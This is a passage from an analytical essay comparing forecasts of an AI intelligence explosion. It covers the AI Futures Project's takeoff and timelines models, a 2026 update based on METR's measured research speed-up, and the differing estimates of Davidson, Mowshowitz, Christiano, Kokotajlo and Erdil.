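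The table gives every case the same initial speed-up, which is probably too high for the cases where AGI arrives early. Companies that reach AGI in 5.3 years have about 28 times as much training compute when they get there as companies that reach it in 3, so they can run far more AI researchers. For this reason, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suspects that a later takeoff would be extremely fast. But in simulations from the group's own model, conditions that make automation powerful after AGI often make it powerful beforehand too, so short timelines and fast takeoffs tend to go together.

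### Where current forecasts fit

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025) describes a late, large explosion. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need without help from AI or larger training runs. Going from an AI that codes better than the best engineers to one that matches the best researchers would probably take 4 years. Reaching an AI vastly better at research would take another 19 years, and reaching superintelligence 95 more. They estimated that AI would speed up this work 5-fold once it could outcode the best engineers and 2,000-fold once it was superintelligent, which shortened more than a century of human research to about a year. Forethought's simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that.

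The group's December 2025 model produced a much less confident forecast. It focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, because better coding helps less and less once a shortage of chips delays experiments. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Using his own settings, Eli Lifland got a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and raised this to 30% after considering what the model left out.

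*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that taste is a more natural measure than Davidson and Houlden's, which converts every improvement into extra workers. It also lets compute grow, so AI can reach superintelligence without the doublings getting faster. But it estimates how quickly taste improves from how fast AI has passed through the human range on other skills, and progress on those skills may not be a good guide to research.

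METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the group's timing forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. All of them now expect an AI that makes human researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

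Several methods contributed to this forecast. Extending the recent rate of progress without accelerating further gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, is the median of the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration.

The February date deserves the least weight. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, an acceleration this large by November had less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the rare runs that match it tends to select those with the strongest feedback, but such an unlikely result could also mean that the model is wrong in some other way. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a smaller acceleration in May 2026, the forecasts moved later. The straight-line method doesn't have this problem, but it can't be used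 to forecast what happens after full automation.

In the four cases, this update moves AGI closer but does not settle whether the headroom is small or large. Davidson examines the second question by breaking the feedback loop into three links. The evidence that better AI supplies more research labour is much stronger than he had thought. He has become only slightly more confident that extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and a bit more confident that extra research effort produces better AI. He still finds it plausible that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace, and he is less convinced than the AI Futures Project that there will be an explosion.

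In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks the group may have gone too far. He gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change such dates a lot.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. If training compute grew 4.5-fold in that year, it would add only 0.65 orders of magnitude, so most of the leap would probably have to come from algorithms. That would require full automation very soon and plenty of headroom, as in the early and large case. If world output then doubled within a year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's 2018 test, even though weaker AI had visibly sped up research first.

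Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who is now at Google DeepMind, disagree mainly about the feedback loop. In Patel's interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50%, and Erdil around 20%, that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will automate all AI research in 2027. He expects the rapid progress that follows to remove many of AI's present weaknesses, including its need for so much data.

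Erdil still doubts that the loop can run for many orders of magnitude on fixed compute and real-world data, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The outcome he considers most likely is therefore closest to the late and small case, although his doubt is about fixed resources, not how far away the limits are.

The probability of an explosion by a given date is the chance of full automation by then multiplied by the chance that the loop runs far enough afterwards. Someone who gave full automation before 2029 a 60% chance, and a long-running loop after that a one-in-three chance, would also arrive at Erdil's 20%, but they would expect AGI more than a decade before Erdil does.
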